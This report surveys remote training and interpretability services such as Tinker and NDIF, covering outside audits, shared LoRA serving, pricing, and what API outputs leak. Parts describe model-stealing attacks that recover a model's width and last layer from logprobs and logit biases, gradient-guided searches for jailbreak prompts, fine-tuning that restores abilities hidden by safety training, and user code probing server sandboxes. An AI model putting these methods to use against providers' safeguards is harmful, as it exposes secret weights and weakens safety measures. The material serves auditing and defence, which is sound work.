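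Returning all the activations would mean transferring a lot of data. The Llama model passes a vector of 8,192 numbers from each of its 80 layers to the next, which is 1.3 MB per token at 16 bits and 1.3 GB for a 1,000-token text. But most experiments need only a small part of this. For example, a probe applied to one layer and one token reads 16 KB and produces a single number.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) takes advantage of this by running the experiment next to the model. The NNsight client turns the researcher's code into a graph of operations, which NDIF then runs. The graph connects to the model through what Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call getters and setters. A getter copies a value from the model's computation into the researcher's operations, and a setter puts a result back.

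Activation patching, a common way to find where a model stores information, shows how this works. The researcher picks two prompts that lead to different answers. A getter copies the activations at layer 40 while the model processes one prompt, and a setter inserts them at the same layer while the model processes the other. If the second answer changes to match the first, the copied activations probably carried the relevant information. The server can compute the difference between the two answers' logits and return only that number.

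The graph must not contain loops. A researcher can't read layer 60 and use the result to change layer 20 in the same pass, because layer 60 depends on layer 20. NNsight can check the shapes of the researcher's arrays before it sends anything, so the researcher can find many errors without using a GPU.

NDIF spreads its largest models over several GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. Each GPU receives the whole graph, and one of them collects the results for the researcher to download. The changes last only for one request, so many people can experiment on the same loaded model without affecting each other. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Petals and Anthropic's internal tool Garçon as the closest earlier work. Garçon lets researchers run arbitrary code inside the model, which is more flexible but would make sharing a model unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy.

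In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF added a roughly constant communication delay. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, activation patching was still faster through NDIF than on the computing cluster used for comparison. NDIF also avoids the wait for a model to load. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' machines and makes users download activations, change them and send them back. It was about as fast as NDIF for ordinary text processing but much slower for activation patching.

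Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies with closed models could adopt NDIF's design while keeping their weights secret, but they did not test the design against attempts to steal them. NDIF's safeguards mainly protect users from each other. For example, users work with copies of the weights, which prevents one person from damaging the model for everyone else but does not by itself keep the weights secret.

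The service is free and gives users an API key when they register, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. It hosts several Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and says NDIF can load other models on demand, including users' checkpoints. A researcher could therefore train an adapter on Tinker, export it and study the adapted model through NDIF, if both services support the model. The named language models are much older than the newest ones on Tinker, so researchers who need to look inside a current model may have to ask NDIF to load one.

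Sources differ on who can use NDIF. Its site describes the models as open for public use, but according to *Remote Execution*, a guide to the interpretability tool lmprobe, NDIF restricts access to people in the United States. Part of NDIF's computing power comes from a US research programme and the DeltaAI cluster, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

NDIF may eventually do more of what Tinker does. NNsight's developers plan to let users define whole fine-tuning runs on the server, including LoRA training, according to the forum post *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*.

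### What auditors gain from deeper access

Outside auditors, who test a company's model for dangerous behaviour, face the same limits as researchers. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies will miss problems. The table shows which of their main techniques each interface supports.

| Technique | Tinker | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes |
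| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients with respect to the prompt | No | Yes |
| Attacks on activations | No | Yes |
| Study of internal mechanisms | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to reveal hidden abilities | Yes | Yes, if the auditor writes the training loop |
| Review of training data, code and internal tests | No | No |

Gradients make it much easier to search for harmful prompts. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 tokens that, when added to a request, make the model comply. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are 2.56 million ways to change one of those tokens. With gradients, one backward pass gives a rough ranking of all these changes, and the auditor can test the best few. Tinker's server computes the necessary derivatives during the backward pass but doesn't return them, so a client has to try the changes and compare logprobs.

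Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-guided attacks on open-weight models. This supports their claim that gradients are powerful, but it also weakens the case for giving auditors gradients from the closed model itself, since an auditor can sometimes use an open-weight model instead.

Casper and colleagues also argue for access to activations on the grounds that prompting can reveal a failure, but no practical number of prompts can prove that a failure never happens. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier cannot tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this than a set of replies without flattery. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, because a better one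 might find what the first one missed. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

Tinker best supports the fine-tuning part of the case for auditor access. Safety training can hide an ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. An auditor who can train the model can therefore test what a user with fine-tuning access, or someone who stole the weights, could make it do.

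*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends prompting as a simpler test that works on any model, carries less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats prompting access as the minimum for a useful audit and examines when auditors need more, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position.

Casper and colleagues base their case on a survey of techniques, not on an experiment comparing what auditors find with different levels of access to the same model. The 2025 research on emergent misalignment is a more direct example, because OpenAI's staff used their access to GPT-4o's activations to find a cause. But they were studying a known problem in their own company's model, so this is better evidence that access helps explain a failure than that it helps an auditor discover one.

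Researchers cannot learn some important facts, such as which models started from the same initial weights, by examining a single model. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have such information, along with training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. No set of training calls would provide these things.

Casper and colleagues describe two other arrangements for studies that no fixed set of calls can support. In one, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and send the finished code to the company to run on the real model. In the other, auditors work at the company's site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Auditors on site could use any method, including those that require the weights. However, Casper and colleagues doubt that companies could hold visiting auditors to confidentiality rules as firmly as their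 own employees, unless outside law backed those rules.

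## How do many users share one copy of the weights, and who pays for what?

Sharing one base model prevents Tinker's users from changing its architecture, but makes the service much cheaper to run. The server loads the frozen weights once and can multiply many users' tokens by each matrix W in a single operation. Only the adapter term, (α/r) BᵤAᵤx for a token from user u, needs that user's own matrices. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, computing Wx takes about 67 million multiplications per token, and a rank-32 adapter adds about 0.5 million.

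Someone with a model to themselves can avoid even that extra work by adding the adapter's product to W once, as Hu and colleagues suggested. On a shared server, that would require keeping a separate copy of W for every user, or subtracting one user's product and adding the next each time the server switched users.

### The memory budget

Full training with Adam usually takes 16 bytes per parameter. The weight and its gradient take two bytes each, and the optimizer needs another 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this comes to 1,120 GB, which matches the figure in *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025). Storing it takes at least 14 GPUs with 80 GB each.

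A frozen base needs only two bytes per weight, or 140 GB. The rank-32 adapter has 414 million parameters and needs 16 bytes for each, which adds 6.6 GB.

| Users training at once | Full training | LoRA, a separate base for each user | LoRA, one shared base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,120 GB | 147 GB | 147 GB |
| 10 | 11,200 GB | 1,466 GB | 206 GB |
| 50 | 56,000 GB | 7,331 GB | 471 GB |

These totals leave out activations, whose size depends on how many tokens the server processes at once. Users who train all the weights cannot share a base model, because their copies of W differ after the first update.

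Sampling doesn't need the optimizer's numbers, so an adapter takes up only 0.83 GB. But the server also has to cache keys and values for all the text it is working on. In the Llama model that is 80 layers × 2 × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. One adapter takes as much memory as about 2,500 tokens of cached text, so a few long replies can take more than the adapter.

### Sharing a model for sampling

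Researchers first worked out how to batch different users' adapters for text generation. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory, which leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that raising the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened each step from 11 milliseconds to only 13 for short sequences, so the GPU generated about 27 times as many tokens per second.

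Earlier systems could get this benefit only when all requests used the same model. Punica added a GPU program that applies each request's own A and B within a shared batch. It served 12 times as many tokens per second as existing systems, while adding 2 milliseconds per token. Punica also sends each new request to the busiest GPU that still has room, so that lightly used GPUs empty out and the provider can release them.

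*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) increased the number of adapters that one machine could serve. It keeps every adapter in the computer's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. While the GPU works, the system fetches the adapters that waiting requests will need next. A single GPU could serve thousands of adapters, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a popular serving program that then had only basic support for LoRA.

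### Sharing a model for training

Training also has to keep users' gradients apart. Write δₜ for the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's output at token t. The gradient for user u's matrix B is then

∂L/∂Bᵤ = (α/r) Σₜ δₜ (Aᵤxₜ)ᵀ

where the sum covers only that user's tokens. The same is true of A. The server can therefore run everyone's forward and backward passes together, as long as it keeps a separate gradient total and separate Adam averages for each adapter. *mLoRA* (2023), an early system of this kind, joined several jobs' data into one large batch and had each adapter compute on its own portion.

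The speed gain in training comes from a different source than in sampling. Training processes whole sequences at once, so even a single job can keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy. Zhu and colleagues found two other kinds of waste.

Adding LoRA to a layer cut its speed by about 40 percent, although LoRA adds less than 1 percent to the number of parameters. Multiplying by the adapter's matrices, A and B, takes little computation, but the GPU has to read and write the layer's large activation arrays several more times. LoRAFusion combines operations that use the same array, which reduces these reads and writes by about a third. It also labels each block of tokens with its adapter, so that one GPU program can use the right matrices for several users and send the gradients back to the right adapters.

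The second kind of waste arises when a model is too large for one GPU. Such models are often trained with pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. A job's second batch can't start until the update from its first batch is finished, so GPUs sit idle while the pipeline empties and refills. Other users' batches can fill this gap because they don't depend on that update. LoRAFusion also packs long and short examples together so that each GPU gets a similar amount of work.

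| Training on a four-stage pipeline | Share of time idle |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, a standard training system, one job at a time | 49% |
| LoRAFusion, 1 adapter | 44% |
| LoRAFusion, 2 adapters | 15% |
| LoRAFusion, 4 adapters | 11% |

With four adapters, LoRAFusion trained on average 1.47 times as fast as Megatron-LM and 1.29 times as fast as Zhu and colleagues' own improved version of mLoRA. Most of the improvement came from adding the second adapter. LoRAFusion keeps each job's updates in their original order, so the results should match separate training except for rounding.

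Sharing can also slow jobs down. *tLoRA* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pair of jobs had 29 percent more total throughput together than apart, while another pair had less. Jobs with different ranks and batch sizes can leave GPUs waiting for one another, and a user who already had plenty of GPUs may lose speed while others gain it. The tLoRA system therefore groups jobs whose needs complement each other and limits how much any one of them may slow down. In tests based on records from real clusters, it raised throughput by 1.2 to 1.8 times.

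Reinforcement learning can leave machines idle for longer. *MARLaaS* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied workloads in which generating replies and waiting for tools took 10 to 100 times as long as the training updates. Its system generates replies for many users together but runs updates for one user at a time. While one job waits for a search result or an update, the others keep the machines busy. Each job still trains only on replies from its own latest weights, so it avoids the stale data of asynchronous training.

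MARLaaS took 3.7 hours to run ten copies of a search-agent job on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Running the jobs one after another took 24.5 hours with separate machines for sampling and training, and 12.7 hours under an idealised arrangement in which sampling and training shared machines and switched instantly. The 12.7-hour figure is probably the fairer comparison. Even with sharing, average use of the processors' computing capacity in the search tests stayed below 9 percent. In a separate test on school maths, most of the benefit came from the first four jobs. A provider may therefore need only a handful of active users per copy of the weights to get most of the speed gain, though the memory saving grows with every user.

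### What a run costs

Tinker charges separately for prefill (the prompt tokens a sampler reads), sampling (the tokens it generates) and training (the tokens in forward and backward passes). Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed these prices per million tokens in autumn 2026.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Prefill (cached) | Sampling | Training | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
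| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion (all) | $0.195 ($0.039) | $0.60 | $0.44 | $49 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion (17 billion) | $0.30 ($0.03) | $1.00 | $1.50 | $121 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | $6.00 ($1.20) | $25.00 | $32.00 | $2,724 |

The example is a modest reinforcement learning run of 100 updates. Each update uses 64 puzzles of 200 tokens, with eight 800-token replies to each puzzle. The run samples 41 million tokens and trains on 51 million. It is also billed for 10 million prompt tokens of prefill, if Tinker charges for the prompt again with every reply and gives no caching discount. On Qwen3-8B, sampling costs $24.58, training $22.53 and prefill $2.00.

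Inkling 2 Small has 74 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but the run costs only about 2.5 times as much. Inkling 2 Small and Kimi are both mixture-of-experts models, which Tinker prices by the number of parameters each token uses.

Caching matters most for agents. On Kimi K3.1 Pro, the 32 million prompt tokens of a 250-turn coding attempt would cost about $192 at full price, but about $38 if nearly all came from the cache.

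Tinker's billing also affects the choice of method. Tinker charges the training price for forward passes that a training client requests, even when no backward pass follows. A two-pass custom loss therefore presumably costs twice as much as a built-in one, although it needs only 1.5 times the arithmetic. To measure a saved adapter's loss on test data, a researcher may do better to get the logprobs through a sampling client. On Qwen3-8B, this costs less than half as much as using a training client if Tinker bills it as prefill.

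### Tokens or GPU-hours

Paying by token suits people who work in short bursts. A researcher might train for 20 minutes, spend the afternoon reading the model's answers, and then try a different reward. The provider bears the cost of idle machines and can reduce it by assigning them to other users. Thinking Machines automatically shifts Tinker's capacity between models as demand changes.

For long, steady runs on small models, renting a whole GPU can be cheaper than using Tinker. Fireworks AI rents out training machines from $8 per GPU-hour. On Tinker, $8 buys about 18 million training tokens on Qwen3-8B, so a rented GPU must sustain more than about 5,000 tokens per second to be cheaper. LoRA training takes roughly four arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so this speed requires about 160 trillion operations per second, or a sixth of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. A well-run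 job could manage that, but the rented GPU loses its price advantage if it sits idle most of the day.

Huynh (2026) estimates in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models that users could run themselves. Huynh was writing for Beam, which sells cloud computing, but Fireworks AI sells both per-token and dedicated access and gives similar advice. In *Own your intelligence*, it recommends per-token billing for trying out ideas and dedicated machines for sustained work.

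The largest models are expensive just to hold in memory, which favours sharing them. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 TB, which fills 35 GPUs with 80 GB each. At $8 an hour each, these GPUs would cost $280 an hour even when idle, so the $2,724 price of the example run would rent them for less than ten hours. Only a group that could keep all 35 busy would save money by renting its own.

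Users of dedicated machines also have to remember to turn them off. On Loops, the training service from Baseten, closing the client program doesn't end a run. An idle run on shared machines adds no token charges, but a dedicated one keeps adding GPU charges until the user deactivates it.

### The same calls on other machines

Many other services and programs now use Tinker's calls or close copies of them. *JoyNexus* (2026), which describes such a service for robot-control models, refers to the group as "Tinker-style systems".

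Baseten Loops uses the same names as Tinker for its main calls, such as `forward_backward` and `optim_step`. Fireworks AI returns Tinker-compatible clients and publishes a guide to moving an existing Tinker loop. Together AI, another AI cloud company, describes a Tinker-compatible service in *Together Post-Training*. It also offers xorl, a training server that people can run themselves. According to Together AI's *Client SDK Overview*, xorl's client follows the Tinker protocol and translates the few field names that differ.

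Other open-source projects do the same. SkyRL announced its version in "SkyRL brings Tinker to your GPUs". TuFT users point Thinking Machines' own client library at a different web address. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* explains that Twinkle modifies the library when a program starts, mainly to remove a check that accepts only Tinker addresses. The rest of the training code can stay the same.

| Service or software | Who runs the machines | Training on offer |
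|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | The provider | LoRA on a shared pool, or LoRA and full-parameter training on dedicated machines |
| Baseten Loops | The provider | LoRA on shared or dedicated machines |
| Together AI's service | The provider | LoRA or full-parameter training, with on-demand or dedicated GPUs |
| xorl | The user | LoRA or full-parameter training |
| SkyRL | The user | LoRA, with several adapters |
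| TuFT | The user | LoRA, with several adapters per base model |
| Twinkle | The user | LoRA |

Full-parameter training removes the main limit of Tinker's adapters, but each user then needs a private copy of the model. Fireworks AI's shared pool, described in *Serverless Training*, therefore allows only LoRA. LoRA's frozen base also saves money in preference training, which compares the model with its starting point. On Fireworks AI, a LoRA user gets that reference model by switching the adapter off, while a full-parameter user needs a second trainer.

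Fireworks AI goes further than Tinker by letting its custom-loss call return embeddings in place of logprobs. These are vectors taken from inside the model, either averaged over the text or read at its last position. The client computes a loss from them and sends derivatives back, so the two-pass method also works on a model's internal values. This helps people who train models for search, but a provider with a secret model would have one more output to protect.

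Servers that accept the same calls may not be equally capable. Yu and colleagues, who were promoting their own system, criticise Tinker and SkyRL for standardising the calls without showing how to schedule many users' work. TuFT's examples use models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and its documentation for version 0.1.9 listed training across several machines as future work.

The spread of the format makes researchers less dependent on one company. Tinker retired all its Llama models in June 2026, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A researcher who had used one of them could run the old training loop on a compatible server, although differences in rounding and default settings might change the result.

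A laboratory could offer the same interface to its own private model. TuFT's configuration file specifies the folder that holds the base weights, and the researcher's program needs only a web address and a key. The server software would have to support the model's architecture, but researchers could keep using the training loops they already write for public models.

The calls alone would not keep the weights secret. In TuFT's introductory example, the client and server run on the same computer, so a user could copy the model's files. The laboratory would have to put the server on machines that its researchers can't log into, and control what the server saves and sends out. Full-parameter training makes this harder because xorl's `save_weights_for_sampler` then writes a complete copy of the trained model, while in LoRA mode it writes only the adapter.

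A laboratory also has a financial reason to prefer adapters on a central server. Fifty researchers training adapters on separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model would need 7.3 TB of GPU memory, and the laboratory would have to guard 50 sets of base weights. Sharing one copy would take less than 0.5 TB.

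## What does each call reveal about the protected model?

One central copy of the weights is easier to guard than fifty. But the server computes every answer from those weights, so every answer reveals some information about them. A provider with a secret base model has to decide how much of that information to reveal. Even if the weights stay secret, a competitor can copy the model's abilities by training another model to imitate it, and a user can train away the developer's safeguards.

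### Sampled tokens

A sampled token depends on the model's logits only through a random draw. With a vocabulary of 128,000, one token carries at most 17 bits. A user could estimate the token probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the results, but this is slow. Measuring a probability of 0.25 to within about 0.01 takes roughly 1,900 draws, and a token with a probability of one in a million may well not appear in a million draws.

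Tokens reveal much more if the user can set biases, which are numbers that the server adds to chosen logits before it picks a token. Commercial APIs have offered this so customers can block or encourage particular words. The smallest bias that gets a token picked shows how far its logit was below the highest one. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured logits this way to about 18 bits of precision, using fewer than four queries per logit and without seeing any logprobs.

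Logit biases can expose the overall level of the logits, which logprobs hide. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so probabilities show only the differences between logits. Chen and Gong (2026) discovered in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding reveals the level. Computers can store only certain numbers, and the gap between neighbouring ones doubles at each power of two. A tiny lead of one token over another can therefore survive rounding when the values are just below 32 and disappear when they are just above it, so which token ranks first depends on the actual level of the logits.

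Chen and Gong's method recovers a pair of logits exactly from at most 52 sampled tokens, given a range that the logits fall in. An adaptive version worked on all 128 test inputs for a small Qwen model in each of three widely used serving programs. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias prevented the leak. The `sample` call in Thinking Machines Lab's reference has no argument for biases, so neither of these methods applies directly to Tinker.

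### Why logprobs matter

Tinker has less need of biases because it returns logprobs outright. Every logprob depends on two internal quantities. One is the final hidden state h, the list of activations that the last layer receives. The other is the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

log P(v) = w_v · h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here w_v is the row of W for token v. A single logprob gives one equation with thousands of unknowns, so it reveals almost nothing about W. Thousands of logprobs for the same position reveal much more, because the logits have far fewer degrees of freedom than there are logits.

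In a toy model with four tokens, the hidden state might be two numbers, a and b, which the model's matrix turns into the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b). Someone who knows this pattern and sees that the first two logits are 3 and 1 can work out the others, 4 and 5. Any two full outputs are enough to reveal the pattern, provided neither is a multiple of the other, because every later output is a weighted sum of those two.

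The 70-billion-parameter Llama model computes 128,000 logits from 8,192 numbers, so at most 8,192 of its output vectors can be linearly independent. As an observer collects more outputs, the number of independent ones stops growing at the model's hidden width. Logprobs differ from logits by one shared number per position, which adds at most one to the count. Rounding errors blur the stopping point, but it still shows up as a sharp drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, and for five of them the measured width was within one of the correct value. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, and found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

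The same outputs reveal the unembedding matrix itself, apart from one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix T,

Wh = (WT)(T⁻¹h)

so a model with the matrix WT and correspondingly altered hidden states would give exactly the same outputs. An attacker can recover WT for some unknown T, but not W. Carlini and colleagues prove that for a transformer of the usual design, nobody can remove this ambiguity completely by looking at logits. If the provider stores the weights in 4 or 8 bits, only the right T would produce valid values, but searching for it is a problem that is intractable in general.

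In the Llama example, the unembedding matrix has about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5 percent of the model.

### What two groups recovered from OpenAI's models

In early 2024, two groups independently exploited this structure in commercial models. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users bias tokens, so the researchers could push any token into the top five and reconstruct the full list of logprobs. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission first. The table gives upper limits on the cost of their queries.

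| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the researchers compared the stolen layer with the real one, using the T that gave the closest match. The typical error was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. They then deleted the data. For the other three models, they estimated what it would cost to extract the layer but did not extract it.

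In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) studied a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the measurement up. Known models of that width mostly have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many per token. The 4,096 width and the parameter count are plausible inferences rather than measurements.

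OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped returning logprobs for prompt tokens. Carlini and colleagues recommended that providers refuse requests that combine biases with logprobs, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper.

Restrictions like these make the information more expensive to extract but don't stop it from leaking. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,000 without logprobs, compared with $410 to $2,700 with them. Once someone has made this map, others can reuse it. Getting another complete list of logprobs then takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000 or more, because 4,096 of the values determine the other 96,000.

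Tinker's current options would restore much of what OpenAI withdrew. Users can get logprobs for prompt tokens, and they can specify which tokens they want without using biases. Thinking Machines Lab limits the size of each request, but a user can resend the same text and specify different tokens. A lab with a secret model would have to limit the total volume or offer fewer options.

A training service that runs losses on the client could not simply remove logprobs, because almost all of those losses depend on them. Adding noise would do more harm than in a chat service, because even small mismatches between the trainer's and the sampler's logprobs can bias reinforcement learning. Changing the model is harder but leaves the calls intact. Carlini and colleagues padded the last layer of GPT-2 Small with random dimensions, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. They also suggest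 splitting the last layer in two with a nonlinear function in between, though the extra layer would take a lot of compute.

### How much is a last layer worth?

Both groups thought the immediate damage was small. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before the last, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Finlayson and colleagues argued that a competitor could not use the width to improve its own model, and that customers benefit from being able to check what a provider is serving.

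That benefit applies to researchers who use closed fine-tuning services. If a model's outputs change but stay within the same 4,096-dimensional space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or some earlier layer. If the space changes completely, the provider has retrained the last layer too. A small, low-rank shift would point to a LoRA update. In principle, a customer could find out whether a job-level API trains adapters that cover the last layer, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for LoRA to future work.

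Later papers have shown that logprobs reveal more than the shape of one matrix. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's output probabilities encode its entire final hidden state, up to a linear transformation. A service that returns enough logprobs therefore reveals that state, up to the same transformation.

Even a few logits can contain more information than a user needs. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave models images and questions about them, then tested what an observer could learn about parts of the image unrelated to the question. The top few logits sometimes revealed as much as projections of the model's full internal activations. This information is about the input rather than the weights, so it matters most when someone other than the user supplied the input.

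*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds a similar low-dimensional structure in logits across whole sequences of text, without examining any weights. The last layer's width does not explain this structure, so outputs may reveal regularities that come from deeper in the model. Recovering weights from these regularities would be much harder.

A recovered last layer would also be more useful if the attacker could resolve the ambiguity in T. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) factors the unembedding matrix into singular vectors to study how a model chooses among tokens, without running the model. Those vectors change when T stretches the matrix, so an attacker with only WT cannot repeat the analysis faithfully. Knowing the matrix up to a rotation would be enough to repeat it.

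One constraint could narrow T down that far. Most models rescale the final hidden state to a standard size, which places it on a sphere, and the last matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipse in many dimensions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, show that logprobs lie on such an ellipse and that its shape identifies the model. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) reports that with the best known method of finding the ellipse, the number of queries grows with the cube of the width. For a width of 8,192, the cube is about 550 billion. The provider knows its own model's ellipse, so it can check whether a set of logprobs came from that model.

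### Losses, metrics and gradients

Thinking Machines Lab's full description of what `forward_backward` returns has no field for gradients, and neither does the matching description in Tinkex, the community version for the Elixir language.

Keeping gradients on the server helps protect the model, because gradients depend on every layer that the backward pass crosses. Carlini and colleagues recount that in 2019, Milli and colleagues showed how to copy a small two-layer network almost bit for bit from its gradients, though none of the methods in that line of work scales to a production language model. Returning the loss reveals nothing further about the model, because the loss depends on the model only through logprobs that the client already has.

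The metrics for mixture-of-experts models can reveal what fraction of its experts a model uses for each token, though not the number used or the total. If the model sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, the reported fraction for a batch with a single token is 8/128, or 0.0625. A provider that wanted to hide its design could withhold such figures without much inconvenience to most researchers.

The small-step method for scoring training examples reveals the dot product of two gradients, even when the gradients themselves stay on the server. Each dot product is a single number that takes a lot of computation to get, so this is a slow way to learn about a model with billions of weights. A downloaded adapter can contain far more information.

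### What an adapter contains

An adapter file holds no base weights, but training computes the adapter from them. To see the connection, write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to a frozen matrix W. The server never applies G to W. It uses G to compute the gradients for the adapter's two matrices:

∂L/∂B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

Only B changes on the first step, because it starts at zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of η, it becomes

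B₁ = −η (α/r) G Aᵀ

The first version of B is therefore the base model's gradient, projected onto the r random directions in A. A user who downloads the file has both A and B, so they can see how G acts in those directions. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix at rank 32, B contains 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as G. With AdamW, Tinker's default optimizer, the user learns less from this first step, because AdamW changes almost every number by the same amount and B keeps mainly the signs of the projected gradient.

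The gradient also carries activations. For training text with tokens t, it is

G = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

where xₜ is the activation vector entering the matrix and δₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector coming out. If only one token contributes, B₁ is proportional to δ(Ax)ᵀ, which includes a summary of x in 32 numbers. At the unembedding layer, δ is the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, minus one for the target. A provider that restricted logprobs but let users download early adapters for that layer would be undermining its own restriction.

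After the first step, the adapter's relationship to W is harder to trace because A changes too, each new gradient depends on the earlier updates, and a finished adapter combines thousands of gradients into one pair of matrices. The adapter depends on W, but that doesn't mean anyone can work backwards from it to W.

The closest published attack, described in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), requires the complete weights of several models, all fine-tuned with LoRA from the same hidden base. Each model's matrices equal the base's plus a different low-rank correction, so comparing the models reveals the part they share. Adapter files alone are not enough, because the attack uses the sum W + (α/r)BA and the files contain only the second term. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes the attack as recovery from multiple "LoRAs", which can give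 the opposite impression. A provider with a secret model should never export an adapter merged into its base, because even a single merged matrix is very close to the original.

Adapters reveal information about their training data. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* uses only an image generator's adapter to estimate how much data it was trained on. *W2T* (2026) predicts attributes of the training data and an adapter's performance, again without running the model. Both results concern the user's secrets more than the provider's. Neither paper tries to rebuild a base model from a collection of adapters, and the size of that risk remains unknown.

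Given this uncertainty, the cautious choice is to keep adapters on the server until the base weights are public. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) set out this policy for that model. Users of a secret model lose less from this than Tinker's other users would, since they couldn't run the adapter elsewhere anyway. They also can't study the adapter's weights, for instance to measure its effective rank, but the server could compute many such figures and return only the results.

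### Activations

Logprobs make weights below the model's last matrix hard to recover, because those weights affect the output only through nonlinear layers. An interface that returns activations removes this obstacle, since a user who sees the values entering and leaving a matrix can solve for it separately from the rest of the model.

Solving for one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix this way takes 8,192 input vectors and the same number of output vectors, which together contain twice as many numbers as the matrix. Copying a whole model the same way means downloading at least as much data as the model's weights, so nobody could do it with an occasional experiment.

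An experiment that runs alongside the model, as on NDIF, can return a single number instead of the activations, but NDIF's users choose what to save. If the model were secret, the provider would have to decide which results to return and how many.

### Code from users and data from neighbours

Some experiments require running the researcher's own code on the server. OpenAI, for example, runs customers' Python graders. A program that runs on the same machine as the weights and can open files could read the weights. It might also contact other computers, use up the memory or probe its sandbox for flaws. The exposure then depends on how well the sandbox isolates the program, and very little on what the interface is designed to return.

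Tinker's two-pass custom losses avoid the problem by keeping the code on the client. Tinker's traced losses reach the server only as a recorded list of tensor operations, and Thinking Machines Lab allows them to use only the `torch` and `math` libraries. The inputs to a traced loss reveal nothing about the model that the loss's author couldn't get from an ordinary call.

The rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. The library traces and checks the function on the researcher's computer, where a hostile user could bypass the check, so the server needs to repeat it on whatever it receives. `torch` also includes functions that load files, so a safe server should accept only a specific list of arithmetic operations. Even an allowed operation can create an array large enough to exhaust the GPU's memory.

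Information can also leak between users on a shared server. When many adapters train in one batch, the server has to send each gradient to the right adapter, and a mistake could train one customer's model on another's text. Tinker lets a program with an access token load or copy a checkpoint from a different account, which is convenient for collaborators but gives administrators another token to protect.

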